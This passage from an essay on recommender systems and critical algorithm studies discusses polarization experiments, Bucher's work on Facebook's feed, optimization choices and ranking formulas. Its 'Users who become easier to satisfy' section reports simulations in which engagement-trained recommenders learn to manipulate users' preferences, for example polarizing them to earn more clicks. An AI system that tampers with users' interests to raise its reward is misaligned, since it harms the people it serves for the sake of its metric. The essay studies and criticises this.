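Milli and colleagues contrast their results with those of an experiment on Facebook's and Instagram's ranking algorithms, published by Guess and colleagues in 2023. Guess and colleagues measured affective polarization, meaning dislike of people in the other party, between two weeks and three months after the experiment began, and found no significant effect. A tweet can briefly make someone feel worse about her political opponents without changing what she thinks of them a month later.

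This result is serious evidence against the claim that ranking makes individual users more hostile within a few months. It is weaker evidence against the claim that ranking has changed politics on a platform. Such an experiment changes the feed for only some users, and people keep writing posts for the usual ranking. If a party has raised its share of negative posts from 50 to 80 per cent to do well on Facebook, a participant whose feed ignores the ranking will still find that 80 per cent of the party's posts are negative. Participants with either feed read posts that the ranking has encouraged, so comparing the two groups cannot detect this effect.

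To measure that effect, researchers would have to change the ranking for a whole country or community, giving authors there a reason to write differently, and then compare it with others. Facebook changed downstream MSI in a few countries, including Ethiopia and Myanmar, but it chose countries already in crisis, which makes them hard to compare with other countries.

Studies cited by Milli and colleagues found that YouTube viewers often reached extreme channels through links on other sites or through their own subscriptions. Critics had often supposed earlier that YouTube's recommendations led people to extreme videos step by step. Ovadya and Thorburn, who want platforms to reward posts that people on opposing sides approve of, accept that researchers still dispute whether digital communication has caused the rise in affective polarization.

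### Users who become easier to satisfy

A stronger claim is that recommenders could change users' tastes without their designers choosing this effect. A recommender trained on later rewards, as YouTube's and Kuaishou's were, can raise its score by finding what a user likes. It could also do so by shifting the user's tastes toward something easier to supply, and the training procedure contains no instruction to prefer the first method.

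Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, define this possibility exactly. They begin with two students, Alice and Bob, who have each clicked on the same three articles about student politics. Alice is interested in politics, while Bob clicked because his friends were in the photographs. The recommender has identical records of the two, but Alice is more likely than Bob to click on an article about national politics. A complete model therefore needs a hidden variable for the user's actual interests, which recommendations can change and which affect the user's next response.

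A recommendation can lead to reward by winning a click directly or by changing the user's hidden interests so that later recommendations win more clicks. Kasirzadeh and Evans call user tampering "learnable" when it is possible to change interests this way and doing so would raise the expected reward. They say that a system "exploits" user tampering if, in at least one situation, it recommends something different from what the same training would have taught it to recommend if recommendations had no effect on people's interests. The second definition matters because a system may never learn to tamper even when tampering is learnable.

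In their simulation, a recommender offers a user 30 political articles, one at a time, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. Users are of five kinds. A strongly left-wing user, for example, starts with a 0.4 chance of clicking on a left-wing article and a 0.1 chance of clicking on a centrist or right-wing one. The recommender's only data are how many articles it has offered from each source and how many of them the user has clicked, so it has no direct information about the user's politics.

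The researchers then added a rule about how users change. Whenever a left-wing or right-wing user gets an article from the opposing side, the rule multiplies her chance of clicking on her own side's articles by a random factor that is above 1 on average, and caps that chance at 0.75. They based the rule loosely on studies in which exposure to opposing views made some people more polarized.

The recommender learns by Q-learning, a standard form of reinforcement learning. For each situation and each possible recommendation, it keeps an estimate of the clicks still to come. After every recommendation it moves that estimate towards

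r + γ × (the best estimate for the next situation)

where r is 1 if the user clicked and 0 if she did not, and γ is 0.999, so later clicks count almost as much as immediate ones. Over many sessions, information about late clicks works its way back to the early recommendations that made them more likely.

A calculation with an invented factor of exactly 1.1 shows the strategy a recommender could learn. If it offers the strongly left-wing user 30 left-wing articles, the expected number of clicks is 30 × 0.4 = 12. If it offers seven right-wing articles first, those bring only 0.7 expected clicks, but each one multiplies her chance of clicking on a left-wing article by 1.1, until that chance reaches its limit of 0.75. The remaining 23 articles, all left-wing, then bring 23 × 0.75 = 17.25 expected clicks. The total is about 18, or 50% more.

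The trained recommender learned a strategy like this. In roughly the first quarter of a session with a left-wing user, it offered mostly centrist and left-wing articles, and her responses revealed her politics. In the second quarter it offered mainly right-wing articles, which she rarely clicked. For the rest of the session it offered left-wing articles, which she now clicked more often. It did the reverse with right-wing users. It offered centrists, whose interests the rule did not change, what they already liked. The same three phases appeared with kinds of user that were not included in its training.

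This is exploitation by the second definition, because once the recommender had identified a user as left-wing, showing her the right-wing articles would serve no purpose unless they changed her interests. The programmers did not instruct the recommender to polarize anyone, but they did write the rule by which users became polarized, and the recommender could not have exploited that effect without it.

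A much simpler policy earned about as many clicks by choosing sources at random for the first ten articles and then sticking with whichever had done best. Kasirzadeh and Evans find this worrying because training repeatedly settled on polarization even though a less polarizing policy did nearly as well. The result could also be reassuring. If the advantage is that small, a company with noisy data might never find the polarizing strategy, or might lose few clicks by forbidding it.

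In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) compared a recommender trained on long-run engagement with a "myopic" one that considered only the next choice. They represented each simulated user's taste as a direction, measured in degrees, and users valued items more the closer they were to that direction. Users began with tastes near 130 degrees. The researchers made users choose less randomly when their tastes were near 80 or 270 degrees, which let a recommender get more engagement from them. Users also tended to adopt tastes that they expected the recommender to satisfy.

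The long-run recommender scored 7.49 for engagement and the myopic one 5.71. When Carroll and colleagues valued the same recommendations by the tastes users had at the start, the myopic recommender scored 1.99 and the long-run one −0.08. The long-run recommender produced more engagement, but with items that would have been worth almost nothing to users before they used the recommender.

People's tastes also change for good reasons, and a listener who comes to love jazz has not necessarily been harmed. Carroll and colleagues therefore made a second comparison, with the tastes users would have developed if the recommendations had been random. The long-run system again did worse. When they trained it with a penalty for departing from both standards, its score by users' original tastes rose to 6.21, while engagement fell to 5.28. They call the loss of engagement slight, but it is 30 per cent,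 which few companies would accept.

The myopic recommender, which was limited to immediate rewards, also moved users in the same direction, though less far. Lankireddy and colleagues reached a related conclusion by mathematically analyzing a recommender that assumes tastes never change, when its users' tastes in fact drift towards whatever they are shown. The less such a system experiments with other items, the more it can polarize its users. Its training does not reward it for changing them, so the shift is a side effect of the false assumption that their tastes are fixed.

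Feedback can produce unequal results among users whose tastes stay the same, without anyone classifying a group or deciding to serve it badly. De Pasquale and colleagues describe a model that predicts badly for some group, perhaps because the original data included few of its members. Those users get worse recommendations and respond to fewer of them, so the next version of the model has less to learn from.

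None of these simulations and analyses shows that a deployed recommender manipulates its users. Kasirzadeh and Evans built the effect that their system exploited into their simulation, and Carroll and colleagues say they chose a setting in which manipulation would be advantageous. Simulated users also lack the friends, newspapers and moods that affect real people. In 2022 Carroll and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet measured how much unwanted influence of this kind occurs in practice.

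The live tests at YouTube and Kuaishou cannot show whether recommenders change people's tastes, because they measured viewing and return visits. Those figures rise both when a recommender finds what people like and when it changes what they like. A company could test for a change in taste by randomly assigning users to a long-run or a myopic recommender and asking everyone to rate the same set of videos at the start and again some months later. If ratings moved towards the kinds of video that keep people watching only in the long-run group, that would be evidence of such a change. Any such study would be limited by a problem that Ionescu, Forsberg and colleagues (2025) describe in *Visibility Allocation Systems*. Platforms change their systems so often that a finding about one version may not hold for the next.

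## 2016 to 2026: Critical scholars take up machine learning and optimization

Critical algorithm studies soon took up machine learning. In 2016 Jenna Burrell published an article on its opacity. In 2017 Adrian Mackenzie published the book *Machine Learners*, and Bernhard Rieder published a study of the Bayes classifier, which assigns items to categories by probability. Bucher (2018) returned to Facebook in her book *If... Then*, drawing on Burrell, Rieder and an earlier article by Mackenzie.

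Bucher's second chapter contrasts programs that learn from examples with programs made of "if . . . then" statements that someone has written. She calls hand-written programs more or less deterministic, because the same input always leads through the same steps to the same output. But a trained network also gives a post the same score every time until engineers retrain it, unless they have deliberately added chance, so determinism does not quite distinguish the two kinds. A trained network differs from EdgeRank because its numbers come from records of behaviour rather than an engineer's estimate.

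Bucher better explains what people still have to decide. A program can't look for the most important stories in a feed until somebody has defined importance as something measurable in the data. She compares two possible measures, how often a user clicks on a type of post and how long the user spends on it, and concludes that the choice depends on "the outcome you want to optimize". YouTube had switched from clicks to viewing time in 2012.

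In the introduction she says that, from Facebook's point of view, a good algorithm is one that predicts better and "ultimately makes people engage and return". Her 2012 article had left open whether Facebook was after comments, time or return visits. The book also describes how users' behaviour feeds back into the system. When Netflix suggests *House of Cards*, she writes, viewers are largely getting back their own processed data.

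### What became of EdgeRank

The fourth chapter of *If... Then*, on the News Feed, reuses parts of the 2012 article. Much of its evidence still comes from Bucher's own Facebook profile between April and August 2011, as she tells readers. She adds that the feed had since gone from newest-first order to a list "governed by machine learning algorithms", and that the more generic idea of a Facebook algorithm had largely replaced that of EdgeRank.

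Bucher therefore corrected her description of the system but kept the argument she built on it. In *Taina Bucher, If . . . Then*, a review of the book, Cao (2019) reports that the chapter still describes a "threat of invisibility" that trains users to participate. Keeping the argument is awkward because screenshots from 2011 cannot show how a feed that learns distributed attention in 2018.

Narayanan's essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute gives other grounds for thinking that the threat has grown. It distinguishes feeds by how a post travels. In a subscription feed, a post reaches the people who follow its author. In a network feed, followers can also pass it on to people who don't. In an algorithmic feed, most famously TikTok's, it reaches the people the software predicts will respond. Most platforms mix these designs, but they have been moving towards the algorithmic one, where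 a large following does not guarantee a large audience. Narayanan cites a study of TikTok accounts in which an account's most viewed video had, on average, 64 times as many views as its median video.

Someone who posts the same sort of video every day may therefore get almost no views for a month and then reach a large audience, which makes it even harder for her to learn what raises a video's ranking.

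Bucher also tracked changes in the wording of Facebook's help page. In late 2013, months after Backstrom had spoken of 100,000 weights, the page described the News Feed algorithm as using several factors, including the number of comments, who had posted and the type of post. Anyone who relied on it would have pictured something like EdgeRank. In the summer of 2014, the public learned that Facebook researchers had changed the mix of positive and negative posts that more than half a million people saw during one week in January 2012. The company then removed the word "algorithm" from the page. By January 2018 Facebook was telling users there that their own "connections and activity" influenced what they saw first.

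Bucher suspects that Facebook wanted to give users back some control, at least in its rhetoric, and some responsibility with it. The newer wording is partly accurate for a ranking fitted to behaviour, since users' activity supplies the data, but it leaves out the company's decision about what to predict from that activity.

The chapter also discusses the people who make the feed at length. New engineers at Facebook went through a six-week boot camp, were told to move fast, and were expected to publish code to the live site within their first week. Bucher argues that this culture is part of the software. The boot camp could plausibly have affected the order of posts, since engineers who release changes that quickly need an equally fast measure, as Seaver's music developers did, but Bucher doesn't trace this connection.

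### One technique, two uses

Rieder's example shows how little a learning technique settles by itself. The Bayes classifier rests on Bayes' theorem, a rule for revising a belief in the light of new evidence. For a spam filter that looks at a single word, the theorem gives

P(spam | word) = P(word | spam) × P(spam) / P(word)

where P(spam | word) is the probability that a message is spam if it contains the word. Take a mailbox of 1,000 messages, of which 400 are spam. The word "prize" appears in 80 of the spam messages and in 6 of the other 600. A new message with "prize" in it is then spam with a probability of 80 / 86, or about 93 per cent. When a filter uses many words, the "naive" version of the method combines the evidence as if each word turned up independently of the others, which is false but often good enough.

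Bucher reports Rieder's view that this is an "algorithmic technique" rather than an algorithm in the strict sense. It becomes something a computer can run only when somebody has specified its details and supplied data. Other techniques leave more to specify, such as the number of layers in a neural network. Software can also choose many of these settings, so a person may decide less than "specify" suggests. Bucher quotes Burrell as saying that the choice of technique depends on the task, how accurately each technique has classified things before, and the computing power available.

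The same arithmetic can rank a feed. Suppose a user clicked on 100 of the last 1,000 posts she saw, and that 20 of those 100 contained an insult, as did 45 of the 900 she ignored. A new post with an insult in it has a 20 / 65 chance of a click, or about 31 per cent, compared with her usual rate of 10 per cent. Only the label has changed, from "spam" to "clicked". But a spam filter's task ends once it has labelled a message correctly, whereas a feed that ranks by clicks will show her more insults, record how she responds, and give people a reason to put insults in their posts.

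Most of Bucher's examples of learned systems are classifiers, such as spam filters. She discusses Facebook's DeepFace program, which recognised faces with 97.25 per cent accuracy, slightly below the human average of 97.53. She also discusses Google's photo app, which labelled two Black people as gorillas in 2015, and asks whose faces Google had used to train it. That question is right for a classifier but not enough for a feed, because even a complete and accurate record of everybody's clicks would leave open whether clicks were worth predicting.

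The field took up machine learning, but in Bucher's survey learning mainly means recognising what something is. Two years later, *Loops, ladders and links* (Fourcade and Johns, 2020) came closer to describing a feed that trains on its own effects. The paper, which has "recursivity" in its subtitle, used examples from social media to examine how people and machine-learning systems learn from each other.

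### Choices inside an optimization problem

Helen Nissenbaum, who wrote about search engines with Introna in 2000, later turned to criticizing optimization itself. *Optimization's Neglected Normative Commitments* (Laufer, Gilbert and Nissenbaum, 2023) examines the standard form of an optimization problem and what somebody has to decide before a computer can solve it. In this form, the decision variables are whatever the decision-maker can set, the objective is the quantity to raise or lower, and the constraints rule out some options.

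The decision, the objective and the constraints each contain judgements of value. Defining the decision assumes who is in charge and limits the inquiry to comparing the listed options. A company that defines its decision as which posts to show each user will not consider whether to rank posts at all. Defining the objective means deciding how much one goal is worth in terms of another. A company can also use constraints to express a value, although they look more neutral. Laufer and colleagues show that a value functions differently as a constraint than as an objective.

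A hypothetical feed with ten slots illustrates the difference. A user spends 50 seconds on an ordinary post and 30 on a local news item. The company wants to increase viewing time, but it also thinks people should see some local news.

| How the company includes local news | News items shown |
|---|---|
| At least two of the ten posts must be local news | 2 |
| Each news item earns a bonus worth 10 seconds | 0 |
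| Each news item earns a bonus worth 25 seconds | 10 |

Under the rule, the program shows exactly two news items, because each additional one would reduce the total by 20 seconds. Laufer and colleagues observe that solutions tend to "bump up against" constraints, so that an organization does only the minimum it has promised. With a bonus of 10 seconds, a news item scores 40, still less than an ordinary post. With a bonus of 25 seconds, it scores 55, and news fills every place. Real posts differ from one another, so a real feed would change less abruptly. The company's opinion of local news was the same in all three cases, but an outsider who saw only the results might have inferred three different opinions.

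The minimum levels in YouTube's 2024 ranking function are constraints of this kind. When YouTube's engineers choose the primary objective, they decide which goal the program maximizes and which goals only need to reach a minimum level.

Laufer and colleagues also discuss what happens when someone solves the same problem repeatedly as if each time were the first. Their example is PredPol, a program that recommended where to send police based on past crime records. Police then recorded more crime where they had been sent, and those records informed the next recommendation. The series of recommendations went wrong as a whole, even though each one could be the best available on the data.

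Their clearest example of a badly chosen target is a program for distributing health services, used on 200 million Americans a year, that predicted patients' future costs instead of their needs. Black patients had historically had less access to care, so the program recommended too few of them for help. The researchers who discovered this could see the program's objective, and they described that access as unusual. Without it, they would have found a racial disparity but had to guess at the cause.

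The article covers logistics and management more than feeds, and it mentions engagement only as a passing illustration. It also warns about the vocabulary of optimization. Replacing "minimize" with "maximize" turns the best possible decision into the worst, and either one is the optimal solution to some problem. With enough constraints, any decision can be made optimal. Critics as well as companies can therefore use "optimized" as the kind of talisman Gillespie saw in "algorithm".

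### Engagement at the core

Brown distinguishes between the core ranking and the full ranking in a ranking formula. The core ranking, a term Brown credits to Cunningham and colleagues (2024), is the weighted sum of engagement predictions, such as the chance of a like, a comment or a share. The full ranking adds estimates of whether a post belongs to a category the platform has defined, such as clickbait or low-quality news.

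Brown reproduces a set of weights in which a like counts 1, a comment 3, a share 10 and clickbait minus 10. In an example using these weights, a celebrity rumour has a 0.10 chance of a like, 0.08 of a comment and 0.03 of a share, and the software estimates a 0.05 probability that it is clickbait. For a friend's announcement of a new job, the figures are 0.15, 0.03, 0.01 and 0.01, in the same order.

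| Post | Core ranking | Clickbait penalty | Full ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Celebrity rumour | 0.64 | −0.50 | 0.14 |
| Friend's new job | 0.34 | −0.10 | 0.24 |

The core ranking puts the rumour first, but the full ranking puts the friend first. A critic trained on Bowker and Star would know to ask who defined clickbait for the penalty, what falls under the definition, and who loses by it. These are good questions about a category that people wrote down, even though a model now decides which posts fit it. The answers would not explain why the rumour was ahead before the penalty applied. To explain that, the critic would need to know that the core predicts responses, and which responses it predicts.

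The size of each part can also mislead. Narayanan says the code that calculates engagement may be only a small fraction of the whole, but still calls it the core logic of the system. Someone who gave every line of code equal attention could reasonably conclude that the platform mostly curates.

Engineers still use the older vocabulary. Ionescu and colleagues define filtering as selecting the items that meet a set of conditions, and sorting as ordering items by a value that a function assigns them. They treat other tools, including recommenders, as combinations of the two, often with a scoring function added. By this definition, a feed driven by reinforcement learning still sorts. The word applies whether an engineer wrote the scoring function or fitted it to data, and a critic's description can be right or wrong about which of these happened.

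### Did the early accounts describe the wrong thing?

The harshest criticism of Bucher's article, Gillespie's chapter and Seaver's "Captivating Algorithms" would be that they misdescribe the systems they discuss. Narayanan comes closest to saying this. He finds the discussion of algorithms in debates about social media superficial, and objects that people treat recommenders as black boxes when the principles are simple and largely public. But he is criticising the public debate, not these three scholars. Cao criticises the concepts in Bucher's book, several of which Bucher introduces and then hardly uses. Neither makes the charge itself, so it is best treated as an argument to be tested, and a fairly strong case can be made for it.

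By 2012 there was public evidence of learned recommendation, yet Bucher wrote of a "predetermined selection mechanism". The title of her later book, *If...Then*, is the basic statement of hand-written code. Gillespie's section on relevance was about criteria, and he treated search engines and feeds together. Narayanan points out that a platform has almost complete control over what it recommends, whereas a search engine is limited by the query. In 2019 Seaver grouped recommenders with spears and baskets rather than with machine learners.

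These choices would matter because, on this view, the early critics taught a generation of readers to look for an editor's criteria inside the system. Someone who thinks a feed applies criteria will ask the company to publish them or to delete the bad one, but a learned feed may contain no such criterion.

The criticism weakens Bucher's account of the formula least, since that account was right whatever system produced her screenshots. Gillespie also had good reason to describe Trends as a set of tests. Neither claimed that every recommender worked this way, and Seaver deliberately set machine learning aside.

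The charge is more defensible as a criticism of how useful the accounts were to later readers. An accurate description of EdgeRank can still be a bad guide to TikTok. Its scope is limited, but it would be unfair to call it a misdescription when the later system did not yet exist.

### Adding what was missing

A milder judgement is that the early accounts were correct but incomplete because they left out learning. Bucher's work supports this view, since she added machine learning to her account of Facebook without withdrawing the threat of invisibility. Narayanan's position is also compatible with it, because he rejects explanations that blame either human nature or the algorithm alone. He argues that patterns such as negativity on Twitter emerge from the two together. On this view, a critic who described only how users respond to a ranking would have been right about half of the process.

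Brown builds on Seaver's observation that recommenders inherited behaviourism's reliance on what people do rather than what they say. A man scrolling through his feed might stop at a video for twelve seconds because he likes such videos, because he cannot look away from something he considers a waste of time, because he hates it, or because his wife was talking to him and he looked up. The system records the same twelve seconds in every case and shows him more videos of that kind. Brown concludes that recommenders work against people's considered wishes "by design", since someone chose to rely on signals that cannot distinguish these cases.

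But Brown describes one result as unintended and emergent. In 2018 Black Netflix users complained that the service's film suggestions seemed tailored to their race. The system was optimized for engagement and used whatever grouping predicted people's choices, and race, or something that closely tracked it, happened to predict them well. In another case the useful grouping might be people who had recently bought a novelty sweater. Seaver's article explains the reliance on behaviour, but explaining how a company could target people by race without deciding to also requires an account of how the system learns.

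This judgement can be too generous. An omission is harmless only if filling the gap leaves the conclusion unchanged. Gillespie's claim that no neutral measure of relevance exists still holds, but his advice to look for a human choice behind a result needs to change. In the Netflix case the choice was about engagement, so a researcher who looked for a decision about race might find nothing and either clear the company or assume that someone was hiding the decision.

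### Who picks the target

A third group of scholars would say that the early critics were right to pay attention to the people behind these systems, and that machine learning makes this more urgent. People still choose what a system predicts, which signals count as evidence, and how much weight each signal gets. The more a company's software learns, the easier it is for the company to attribute the outcome to users or data, as the rewording of Facebook's help page suggests. This group includes Laufer and colleagues, and Gillespie in his 2014 draft on the word "algorithm".

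In *A New Framework for Understanding Algorithmic Feeds and How to Fix Them*, Edelson compares feeds to vehicles, which manufacturers build for different environments and purposes. She says that social media companies' business models drive the decisions of the people who design their algorithms, and the safest choice is not always the most profitable one for feeds or for cars.

Bhaskar Mitra, an independent researcher who used to work on neural networks for search, addresses computer scientists in *Towards Critical IR Theories and Practices* (2026). He complains that specialists in search and recommendation have spent years on making systems fair or transparent without saying what kind of society they want or asking who controls the systems. He sees little evidence that the large body of work on fair ranking has affected the dominant search platforms. Researchers who propose a fairer ranking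 have no power to make a company use it.

Mitra would also be wary of the quality terms in Brown's full ranking. He argues that if a platform adds an estimate of each post's social value to the formula, whoever controls the platform becomes the gatekeeper of acceptable speech. He wants the people affected to help decide such things, and researchers to be free to refuse a project altogether. Mitra ties his programme to explicit political commitments, including anti-capitalism, but readers who reject those commitments can still want to know who set the weight on low-quality news.

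The difficulty for this position is that a platform can choose a setting without choosing its result. Narayanan illustrates this with a simulation in which users reshare a post through a network. Without intervention, the post reaches most of the network. When the platform makes each user 10 per cent less likely to see the post, its reach hardly changes, but at 20 per cent, its reach falls to about a tenth.

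The jump occurs because a post keeps spreading only if each share leads, on average, to more than one further share. Without a penalty, the average in this example is 1.15. A 10 per cent cut lowers it to 1.035, so the post still spreads. A 20 per cent cut lowers it to 0.92, so each round is smaller than the last and the post dies out after about a dozen shares. A moderator who moved the setting from 10 to 20 might believe that she had only doubled a mild penalty. The example involves no learning, so the excuse that results were unforeseen is not unique to learned systems.

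Laufer and colleagues accept that some consequences are too remote or anomalous to foresee, but argue that once a failure is known and documented, it can inform a standard of care for the next designer. That seems right, and it applies to Facebook's reshares once staff had described the problem to Zuckerberg. People are responsible for the optimization target from the start, and for a side effect from the time they knew or should have known about it.

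How far people can steer a recommender system by choosing its target is partly an empirical question. The drop in views after YouTube stopped aiming for clicks suggests that changing the target has an effect, but nobody has shown that its engineers could have predicted which kinds of video would gain. Outsiders would need to see what the company aimed for and what it expected to judge how much the engineers could have known. Laufer and colleagues recommend that companies document their optimization problems for this purpose, but warn that outsiders can't tell from the model alone whether someone left a value out carelessly or on purpose. The code that xAI released in January 2026 doesn't even include the full model, because it omits the values of the weights.
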